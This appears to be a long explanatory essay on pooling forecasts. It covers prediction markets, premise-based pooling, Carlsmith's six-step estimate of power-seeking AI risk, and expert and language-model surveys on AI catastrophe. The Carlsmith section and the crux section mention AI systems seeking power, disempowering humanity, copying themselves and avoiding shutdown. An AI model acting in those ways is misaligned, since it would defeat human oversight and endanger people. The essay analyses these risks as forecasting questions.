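Stated probabilities scored better than market prices in the first half of the time a question was open, at 0.232 to 0.271 (lower is better). The market was slightly ahead in the second half, at 0.185 to 0.191.

On easier questions, market prices and averaged opinions may be about equally accurate. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) examined thousands of sporting and film events and found that markets had only a small advantage over polls and simple statistical models.

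If everyone in a group has seen a market price, it is shared evidence, and the group can use it as the public odds. Suppose the price is 70%, and two forecasters who have seen it each have independent private evidence that raises their estimate to 80%. The public-odds formula gives odds of 4 × 4 ÷ 2.33 = 6.9, or a probability of 87%. This assumes the price doesn't already reflect their private evidence, which is less likely to be true in a busy market.

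### Polymarket and Kalshi

Recent studies of Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest public prediction markets, compare prices with different benchmarks. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compare them with statistical models based on opinion polls. In the month before the 2024 US presidential election, Kalshi and three other betting sources had daily Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 for the national result, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

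These scores correspond to giving Donald Trump a steady 57–59% and 50–51% chance of winning, respectively. His win was less than 1.2 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, so the national race is very weak evidence about which method is better. Kalshi also did better in all seven battleground states and in a group of nineteen Senate races, though many of those results depended on the same polling errors.

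Using data supplied by Kalshi, Crane and Strumpf also studied who sets the price. Traders who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and their positions were unrelated to the politics of their home areas. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites a similar finding that a small minority of skilled accounts drives Polymarket's accuracy. Crane and Strumpf conclude that markets are not averaging mechanisms, but their model treats the price as an average weighted by dollars. Their data show that the weights are very unequal, but do not show that traders combine one another's evidence.

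Other studies use different benchmarks. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) compares Polymarket with traditional polls, which ask people how they will vote and don't give a probability of winning. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright, which found that Kalshi was at least as accurate on inflation and unemployment as Bloomberg's survey of economists. That survey pools forecasts without weighting them by past accuracy or extremizing them.

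*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares prices with outcomes instead. On both sites, political prices tended to be too close to 50%, so moving them further from 50% should help. The right correction varied with the subject and the time left. Extremizing didn't improve the prices that Dana and colleagues studied, so a factor from one market may not suit another.

### What distorts prices

When few people trade, the latest price may be old, or may reflect one person's opinion. Kalshi opened markets on 24 House races six days before the 2024 election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. A poll-based model was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.192 compared with 0.241 for the markets. Dana and colleagues found that prices did worse relative to stated probabilities when the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell was wide.

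Limits on stakes also make it harder for traders to correct a wrong price. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the 2024 presidential race, worse than the other markets. In its 2016 market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, so traders' own preferences affected their bets.

Fees matter most for unlikely events. If a trade costs 2 cents per contract, someone who is sure the right price is 1 cent gains nothing by correcting a price of 3 cents, so the price stays at three times the true probability.

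Long waits have a similar effect, because traders could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose savings accounts pay 4% a year and the exchange pays nothing. A bet against an impossible event priced at 10 cents costs 90 cents and returns $1. If the payout is five years away, the return is about 2% a year, so nobody has a reason to make the bet, and the price can stay at 10%. Over the same period, a contract that pays $1 on a certain event is worth only 82 cents today. Dana and colleagues cite a study by Page and Clemen that found that markets do price distant events too close to 50%.

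Manipulation is expensive if other traders recognize it. Suppose the price in the earlier example is correctly 94%, and someone who wants the event to look uncertain pushes it down to 50%. The manipulator loses $47 on average, and whoever moves the price back gains the same amount. Dana and colleagues cite experiments by Hanson and others in which such attempts usually failed.

But traders can't always tell a manipulator from someone with good evidence. When large bets on Trump moved Polymarket's prices in 2024, the economist Rajiv Sethi told the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was the likely cause. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

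Herding starts when traders make the opposite mistake and see new evidence in a price change that contains none. If Bob read the same report as Ann but thinks she bought for some other reason, he counts the report twice and moves the price from 80% to 94%. A third reader who makes the same mistake moves it to 98%. The traders have then multiplied the odds three times for one piece of evidence, even though all three have money at stake.

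### Markets on human extinction

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct can't pay its winners, because nobody would be left to collect. It is worthless to a buyer whether they think extinction is 10% or 90% likely. Someone might still pay a few cents for it, hoping to resell it for more, but the next buyer couldn't collect either. A price near zero is therefore no evidence that the probability is low.

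Smaller catastrophes cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a trader gives a catastrophe probability p and, if it happens, has a chance s of surviving with money that is still worth something. If she cares only about money she can spend, the most she should pay for a $1 contract is

ps ÷ (ps + 1 − p) dollars

When p is 10%, she should pay 10 cents if she is sure to survive, about 5 cents if her chance of survival is one half, and nothing if she is sure to die.

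People who disagree about extinction can still bet if the doubter pays first. The doubter hands over $100 now, and the believer repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. With interest at 4% a year, the doubter needs at least $148 to break even. A believer who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and so of never having to repay, can offer up to $164.

In effect, this is a loan at up to 5.1% a year instead of 4%. The whole disagreement about extinction changes the interest rate by about one percentage point, and an ordinary risk that the borrower won't repay could easily change it by more. We could therefore infer little about the probability of extinction from the rates people accept.

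Forecasting sites that award points instead of money have the same problem. They can score an extinction forecast only if humanity survives, and then whoever said 0% always gets the best score. Markets and scoring rules can work for a disaster that leaves most people alive, but someone then has to estimate separately how likely that disaster is to lead to extinction.

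## Pooling estimates that are built from several steps

A forecaster can estimate the chance of extinction in two steps, multiplying the chance of a disaster by the chance that the disaster kills everyone. A group of forecasters who do this can combine their estimates in two ways. Conclusion-based pooling combines their final figures, while premise-based pooling combines their figures for each step and then multiplies the results.

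The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose two forecasters agree that the steps are independent, and the group uses arithmetic means:

| One forecaster's steps | The other's steps | Their final figures | Average of the final figures | Product of the averaged steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10% and 90% | 9% and 9% | 9% | 25% |
| 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% | 81% and 1% | 41% | 25% |

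In the first row, premise-based pooling gives 25% although both forecasters say 9%. Dietrich and List (2017) defend this kind of result in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. They argue that agreement about a compound event can be spurious, because people may reach the same figure for conflicting reasons.

### Why the answers differ

If p and q are a forecaster's probabilities for two independent steps, then across the group

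average of pq = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance is positive if people who give one step a high probability tend to give the other a high probability too. It is −0.16 in the first row of the table and +0.16 in the second, which accounts for the whole difference.

This happens because linear pooling doesn't preserve independence. In the first row, the averaged opinion gives each step 50% and both together 9%. The second step therefore has only an 18% chance once the first has happened, although neither forecaster sees any connection between the steps. The 18% reflects Raiffa's adjustment. If the first step happens, the forecaster who gave it 90% should get nine times the weight of the other, and that forecaster thinks the second step is unlikely. Premise-based pooling keeps the weights equal throughout.

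Dietrich and List report that geometric and multiplicative pooling also fail to preserve independence in general. Both methods do preserve it here if the group pools over all four combinations of the two steps. Geometric pooling then gives 25% in both rows. If the group instead takes the geometric mean of the odds for the final figures alone, it gets 9% and 17%.

A group may not always need to preserve independence. Dietrich and List think preserving it matters when it reflects how causes work, but not when the probabilities happen to make the events independent.

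### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

The same choice arises with votes. Suppose a university gives tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. One of three voters thinks a candidate is good at both, another approves only of her teaching, and the third approves only of her research. A majority approves of her teaching and a majority of her research, but only one voter thinks she should get tenure. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

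Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compare the accuracy of the two procedures. In the model, which they also set out in *Democracy and Argument*, voters judge each quality independently and are equally reliable. Suppose each judgment is right 60% of the time, and half of all candidates have each quality. Their formulas then give these chances of a correct decision:

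| Procedure | 3 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each quality | 71% | 98% |
| Vote on tenure directly | 73% | 75% |

In the large group, direct voting almost always rejects good candidates. Each voter has only a 36% chance of recognizing that a good candidate has both qualities, so a majority of the 101 voters almost never does. Direct voting is slightly better in the small group because a voter who mixes up which quality a candidate lacks still correctly votes no.

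Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the premises is more accurate in most cases. Direct voting can be better when the group is small, the voters are unreliable, and few candidates have each quality. If the group also has to be right about both qualities, voting on the premises is always better. A group of three voters meets this standard 42% of the time when voting on the premises, compared with 30% when voting directly.

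These results apply only loosely to probabilities, which lose less information than votes.

Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the premise-based answer can depend on how finely the group divides the premises, and this problem carries over to pooling probabilities. Suppose a step can happen by either of two independent routes. One forecaster gives the routes 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Both forecasters then give the step 91%, so pooling their estimates for the step also gives 91%. Pooling their estimates for each route first gives 50% per route, which makes the step only 75% likely.

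### Matching the method to the evidence

Premise-based pooling works well when people have private evidence about different steps. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% on each of two independent steps. One has evidence that raises the first step to 90%, and the other has equally strong evidence for the second. Each gives a final estimate of 45%. Someone with all the evidence would give each step 90%, for a final estimate of 81%.

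The group can get 81% by multiplying its members' odds for each step, with the usual correction for the prior. Simple averaging gives 49% when done step by step, slightly better than the 45% from averaging the final figures. Multiplying the odds of the final figures and correcting for their prior of 25% gives only 67%, because those figures don't show which step each person knows about.

Final figures can be even more misleading in the first row of the opening table. If both forecasters started at 50% on each step, their evidence about each step cancels out, and the right figure is 25%. But each forecaster's final figure fell from 25% to 9%, so multiplying the odds of those final figures and correcting for the prior gives 3%.

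Pooling by step also lets the group give a specialist more weight on her own subject. The earlier rule that a person's weight must be the same for every event doesn't apply to logically unconnected steps, although Dietrich and List prove that it can still apply when the steps are connected.

Averaging final figures works better than averaging each step when each person's views on the steps come from a single outlook. Suppose one forecaster thinks governments handle new technology badly and gives each of two failures a 90% chance, while another thinks they handle it well and gives each 10%. Their final figures for both failures happening are 81% and 1%. If one of these outlooks is right and they are equally likely, the correct probability is the average, 41%. Averaging by step gives 50% for each failure and 25% for both, because it ignores that a first failure is evidence that the second will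 happen too.

Final figures also have the advantage when the listed steps leave out some routes to the outcome. The full probability is

P(outcome) = P(all the listed steps happen) + P(the outcome happens some other way)

A group that pools its estimates for each step needs a separate estimate for the last term, which a forecaster's direct estimate of the outcome should already include.

### Carlsmith's six steps

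*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. It splits the argument into six steps and gives the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The table also gives the mean for nine invited reviewers who answered every step, and the medians from a separate study by the forecasting company Good Judgment.

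| Step | Carlsmith | Mean of nine reviewers | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 62% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 67% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 52% | 58% |
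| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 58% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 53% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 84% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Using low and high values for the original steps gave overall estimates from about 1% to 40%. These estimates are several years old, so they are more useful as an example of pooling than as current forecasts.

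The nine reviewers' mean product is close to Carlsmith's, but the twelve people who reviewed the report disagreed enormously. Their own overall figures ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. For the nine with complete answers, we can multiply each person's steps to get a final figure and then compare the two ways of pooling:

| Average used | Pool the final figures | Pool each step, then multiply |
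|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 4.6% |

The arithmetic mean of the final figures is twice the premise-based result because reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to give other steps high probabilities too. Two reviewers, with products of 44% and 30%, account for almost three quarters of that mean. The geometric mean is low mainly because of one reviewer, whose steps multiply to about 0.00002%. Without that reviewer, the geometric mean rises from 1.3% to 5.2%.

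With medians, premise-based pooling gives the higher answer. Most reviewers gave at least one step a probability low enough to make their product small, but they chose different steps, so the median for each step doesn't reflect these low probabilities.

The reviewers had all read the same report, and their answers to different steps were related, so much of their disagreement probably came from their general outlooks. That favours pooling their final figures. If the first four steps happened and we reweighted the reviewers by the probability each had given to this, the average probability of the fifth step, human disempowerment, would rise from 53% to 74%. Premise-based pooling with equal weights still uses 53%, which ignores the evidence from the first four steps about whose outlook was right.

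The 11.2% figure would be correct if exactly one of the nine outlooks were right and each were equally likely to be the right one, but nobody has shown that. Some reviewers may also have known more than others about particular steps.

The superforecasters' estimates show a large gap too. Their median probability for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. We can't tell from the medians alone whether individual forecasters' final figures were inconsistent with their steps, because the median of the forecasters' products needn't equal the product of their medians.

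The superforecasters' largest disagreements with Carlsmith were on the last three steps. The final step is partly an ethical question about how bad it would be for AI systems to take permanent control. A reader who accepts the superforecasters' other figures but puts this step at 95% gets an overall estimate of 0.5% instead of 0.2%. Separate steps make it easy to substitute figures in this way and to update the estimate. For example, if the first step came true and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's original 5.1% would become 7.9%.

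### Uncertainty about each step

An essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, argued that multiplying typical answers hides how often the risk could be very low. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk about steps like Carlsmith's, but assuming advanced AI had been invented. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

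About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from a calculation that ignored the spread of answers. The essay concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The opening example shows how the typical product can be so low. Suppose we independently draw a probability for each of two steps, with equal chances of 10% and 90%. The product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The median is 9% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 13%, but the arithmetic mean is 25%, the product of the two steps' average probabilities.

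One objection is that someone who doesn't know which world they are in should use the arithmetic mean. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, the probability of catastrophe is 41%, however we describe the typical world. A reader of the essay asked what could justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds, and the random draws don't justify it. The geometric mean may still be a reasonable way to pool opinions, for the separate reasons given earlier.

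The method comes from work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations. The average number of civilizations can be misleading in that problem, because if a coin toss decided whether the universe had ten billion civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. By contrast, if a coin toss decided whether catastrophe was certain or impossible, the average probability would be 50%, which is also the probability of catastrophe.

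Drawing each step from a different person also removes the correlations between one person's answers to different steps. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, this would give a mean of 5.6%, whereas keeping each person's answers together gives 11.2%.

Critics also pointed out that the simulation varies the probabilities but keeps the list of steps fixed. Including other routes to catastrophe would raise the estimate. Other changes could lower it. In a follow-up essay, letting either catastrophe or a solution to the alignment problem come first reduced the estimated risk by about a third.

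The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. In the survey, answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI accounted for much of the difference between low-risk and high-risk combinations, so the essay recommended more research on that step.

### Do long chains make estimates too low?

The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of several stages often gives an estimate that is too low, an error he calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

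Yudkowsky identifies three causes:

- People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If Trump had already won four stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.
- They leave out other routes to the outcome.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding steps lowers the product.

The last effect can be large. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%. If a cautious forecaster gives each step 85%, the product is 38%.

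In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related point about models in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and catastrophe. Grossi argues that if we have no reason to favour particular probabilities, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears. For example, if four layers each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6% if they are independent, but 50% if they always fail together.

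Yudkowsky also criticized Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, is to work. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) replies that every step was already conditional on the earlier ones, and that the alternative routes people had suggested were very unlikely. Kaufman admits that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and to update fully on that. An early version of the estimate also had so many separate allowances for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, a good example of Yudkowsky's third cause.

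Kaufman defends the method because it makes people think through what has to go right, which helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. Businesses also use it successfully to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. Businesses can measure how many people complete each stage, but nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate Carlsmith's steps.

Carlsmith acknowledges all three causes and replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. A three-step version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%. The agreement is a weak check because Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for other routes involving power-seeking AI.

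The evidence that long chains usually lower estimates is weak. Silver's forecast is a single case, chosen because it went wrong. One of Carlsmith's reviewers gave an overall probability of 65%, while that reviewer's probabilities for the individual steps multiply to 44%. For most of the nine reviewers, however, the two figures nearly matched. Average direct and multiplied estimates were also similar in the survey of 42 people, but respondents answered both kinds of question, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

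The direction of the bias also depends on the question. Suppose avoiding catastrophe requires six steps to go right, each with a true probability of 95%. The chance of catastrophe is then 26%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% arrives at 62%. One of Carlsmith's reviewers argued that survival, not catastrophe, required many things to happen.

A group can check for these problems by asking everyone for a direct probability before showing them the steps. If a forecaster's direct figure is higher than the product of her steps, she can look for a missing route or a step where she hasn't fully accounted for the earlier ones. If she finds neither, she may need to lower her direct figure.

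## Reading a pooled probability of AI catastrophe

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are pooled from people's direct answers, not built up from separate steps like Carlsmith's. A figure such as "10%" means little until we know the event, the deadline, who answered and the kind of average used.

The largest recent exercise is the June 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimate was 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow one it is still only a capable assistant.

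In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most work on AI safety or related risks, so they had probably already concluded that the danger is serious.

An older survey is still widely quoted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About half of them answered the question in the last row of this table:

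| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, assuming rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Panel experts, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | Median 2% |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
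| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't convert this opinion about policy into a probability, because one researcher might favour slowing down at a 1% risk while another accepts a 20% risk for the benefits.

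### Different questions

The events in the table overlap, but none of them includes all the others. If a pandemic designed with AI killed a billion people, it would fit the panel's definition but not the researchers'. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, the opposite would be true. Someone who gives an AI takeover a 35% chance, and thinks a takeover would lead to extinction a quarter of the time, could truthfully report either 35% or about 9%.

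The summit question also didn't mention AI, so the answers may include risks from nuclear war or engineered diseases. The panel's estimates suggest how much those other risks could matter. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The median share of the total risk attributed to AI was about two thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

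Each of the panel's two figures assumes a particular scenario, so an overall probability also requires a probability for each scenario. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70% would get an overall probability of 4.4%, leaving aside the panel's moderate scenario. The panel's published 23% for rapid progress can't be used as a weight, because it is a prediction of how panelists will answer in 2030. Even with good weights, the result would be rough, because panelists who expect rapid progress may also think it more dangerous than the others do.

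The deadline can matter as much as the scenario. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Well-known individual estimates have different deadlines and conditions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no deadline, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

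An average of these four numbers wouldn't be the probability of any event. Converting them to one deadline requires assumptions about how the risk is spread over time. A 10% risk over the next ten years implies a risk of about 54% by 2100 if every decade is equally risky, but barely more than 10% if nearly all the risk falls in those ten years.

Wording also affects the answers. Another question in the 2023 survey asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome. "Extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment had the same median but a mean of 16.2%, even though it covered a narrower category. The wording therefore seems to have affected mainly the high answers, which influence a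 mean much more than a median. Perhaps seeing good outcomes in the same list made some people lower their highest estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist perspective.

### Two experts at 10%

Suppose that two experts answer exactly the same question and both say 10%. Every average of their answers is 10%. If their evidence is independent, the right figure depends on the probability they started from:

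| Starting probability | Each expert's evidence | Right figure if the evidence is independent | Right figure if it is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 to 1 in favour | 55% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1 to 1 in favour | 19% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.25 to 1 against | 5% | 10% |

Two experts might each start with a 5% probability of catastrophe (odds of 1/19) and reach 10% (odds of 1/9) after seeing independent evidence. Their combined odds are then 1/9 × 1/9 × 19 = 0.23, a probability of 19%.

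Two people who agree on 10% could together have good evidence that catastrophe is more likely than not, or good evidence that it is unlikely, depending on the probability they started from. Rain forecasters in Phoenix can base their starting probability on how often it rains there. People dispute even the starting probability for AI catastrophe, because there is no record of how often a species survives building machines more capable than itself.

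Some reports of 10% may also have little evidence behind them. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use the number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Multiplying the odds of people who use it that way would treat the shorthand as evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### How much of the evidence is shared

Much of the case for and against a high risk consists of arguments that anyone can read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after people heard some of these arguments. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin raised counterarguments. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the risk, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded.

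Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. We would expect this if the experts already knew the arguments, but ten people is a very small sample, and people with fixed opinions would not have raised their estimates either. Familiarity with the subject had no significant relation to people's estimates before the event. Afterwards, people less familiar with it gave higher estimates, so the experts may also have known objections that didn't come up at the event.

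The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. All 89 people had heard the same conversation that evening, so the rise reflects one set of arguments and would be no stronger evidence if a thousand people had attended.

Forecasters share one another's numbers as well as arguments. In September 2026, a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, got over 110 million views, and Hubinger's estimate spread with it. Axios lists similar figures that were already public, including 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. A forecaster who moves towards these numbers absorbs the mistakes behind them as well as the evidence.

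The public-odds formula is little help here, because with a large group it needs a very precise estimate of the public odds. If ten experts each give a probability of 10%, the formula gives 24% if the public evidence alone supports 9%, and 4% if it supports 11%.

Private evidence is most likely to come from inside the laboratories, where staff can see unreleased models and the results of internal safety tests. Averaging over a broad panel gives such evidence very little weight. Suppose 95 of 100 panelists say 10%. The other five would say the same, but they work at one laboratory and know of a test result that counts 4 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, so they say 31%. That is the right figure for the whole panel, since the other 95 would also say 31% if they knew of the result. The geometric mean of the panel's odds gives 10.6%, the arithmetic mean of its probabilities gives 11.0%, and the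 median is 10%.

A survey of that laboratory's staff would give the test result its full weight. But the survey would also depend more on who chooses to work there, and the private evidence could just as easily be reassuring. The best solution is for staff to publish the result. Some insiders have made what they know public. Hubinger, for example, has said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

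### Language models that say 10%

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk gave 241 language models from 33 developers the question researchers had answered in 2023, asking each model five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

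If the models were independent forecasters, their agreement would be overwhelming evidence. Combining 241 reports of 10% with a starting probability of 5% would give odds of about 10⁷⁷ to 1 that AI will cause extinction or something similar, while a starting probability of 20% would give odds of more than 10⁸⁵ to 1 that it won't. Neither figure is believable, because the models learned from much of the same text.

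Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written and the later training companies used to make the models behave as intended. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The rest may have relied on such sources without mentioning them, since the models probably saw the question and its published answers in training. The standard deviation between models fell from 5.5 percentage points among the older half to 3.4 among the newer half. Newer models may have more training text in common, including more published estimates.

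The study measures the models' typical answer precisely. The standard deviation across models was 4.6 points, so the standard error of the mean is only about 0.3 points. We can use that to predict what another similar model would probably answer, but not to judge how close the answer is to the real risk. We can't estimate the correlation between the models' errors from one question that hasn't resolved. If it were 0.65, as Kim and colleagues found for models from different companies rating résumés, all 241 models together would provide about as much information as 1.5 independent forecasters.

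Two of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the range given as plausible. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. Until someone does that, the models' estimates give a reader who has already seen the human surveys little reason to change their own.

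### What exchanging reasons achieved

People can at least try to find out why they disagree. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. For the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, Grace and colleagues give these medians from the tournament:

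| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| 15 general existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', even though everyone had a reason to persuade the others.

The track records of superforecasters and specialists in the tournament give no reason to favour either group. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both had underestimated AI progress, so no weighting of their forecasts could have corrected the error.

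Faster progress than expected should probably raise estimates of the risk, since the 2026 panel's median was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow. But accuracy over three years is weak evidence about a forecast for 2100, especially when the groups disagree mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

A smaller project in April and May 2023 studied the disagreement directly. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven specialists who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

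| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |

The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

The groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

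### Private evidence or different starting points

The project's results suggest that private evidence explains little of the gap. To explain all of it, the two sides' private evidence would have to differ in strength by a factor of 208. Even if they split this equally, each side would need evidence worth about 14 to 1, in opposite directions. People with evidence that strong would surely have mentioned most of it in eight weeks of debate. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation either, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

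The participants knew one another's views and hardly changed their own, so Aumann's theorem suggests that they weren't perfect reasoners with a common prior. They probably started from different priors, interpreted the evidence differently or doubted one another's judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

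The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would then far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

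The 2026 panel shows a similar pattern. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with the median expert's 62%, so superforecasters are not simply more optimistic about AI. In their explanations, forecasters extrapolated differently from evidence that everyone can see. They disagreed about whether harm would grow enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first.

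Some evidence may still be private. The project took place in 2023, and laboratory staff have seen a great deal since then. Specialists may also have good reasons that they can't put into words well enough to defend in a debate. But different priors and different readings of the same evidence explain this gap far better than private evidence does.

### Averaging two camps

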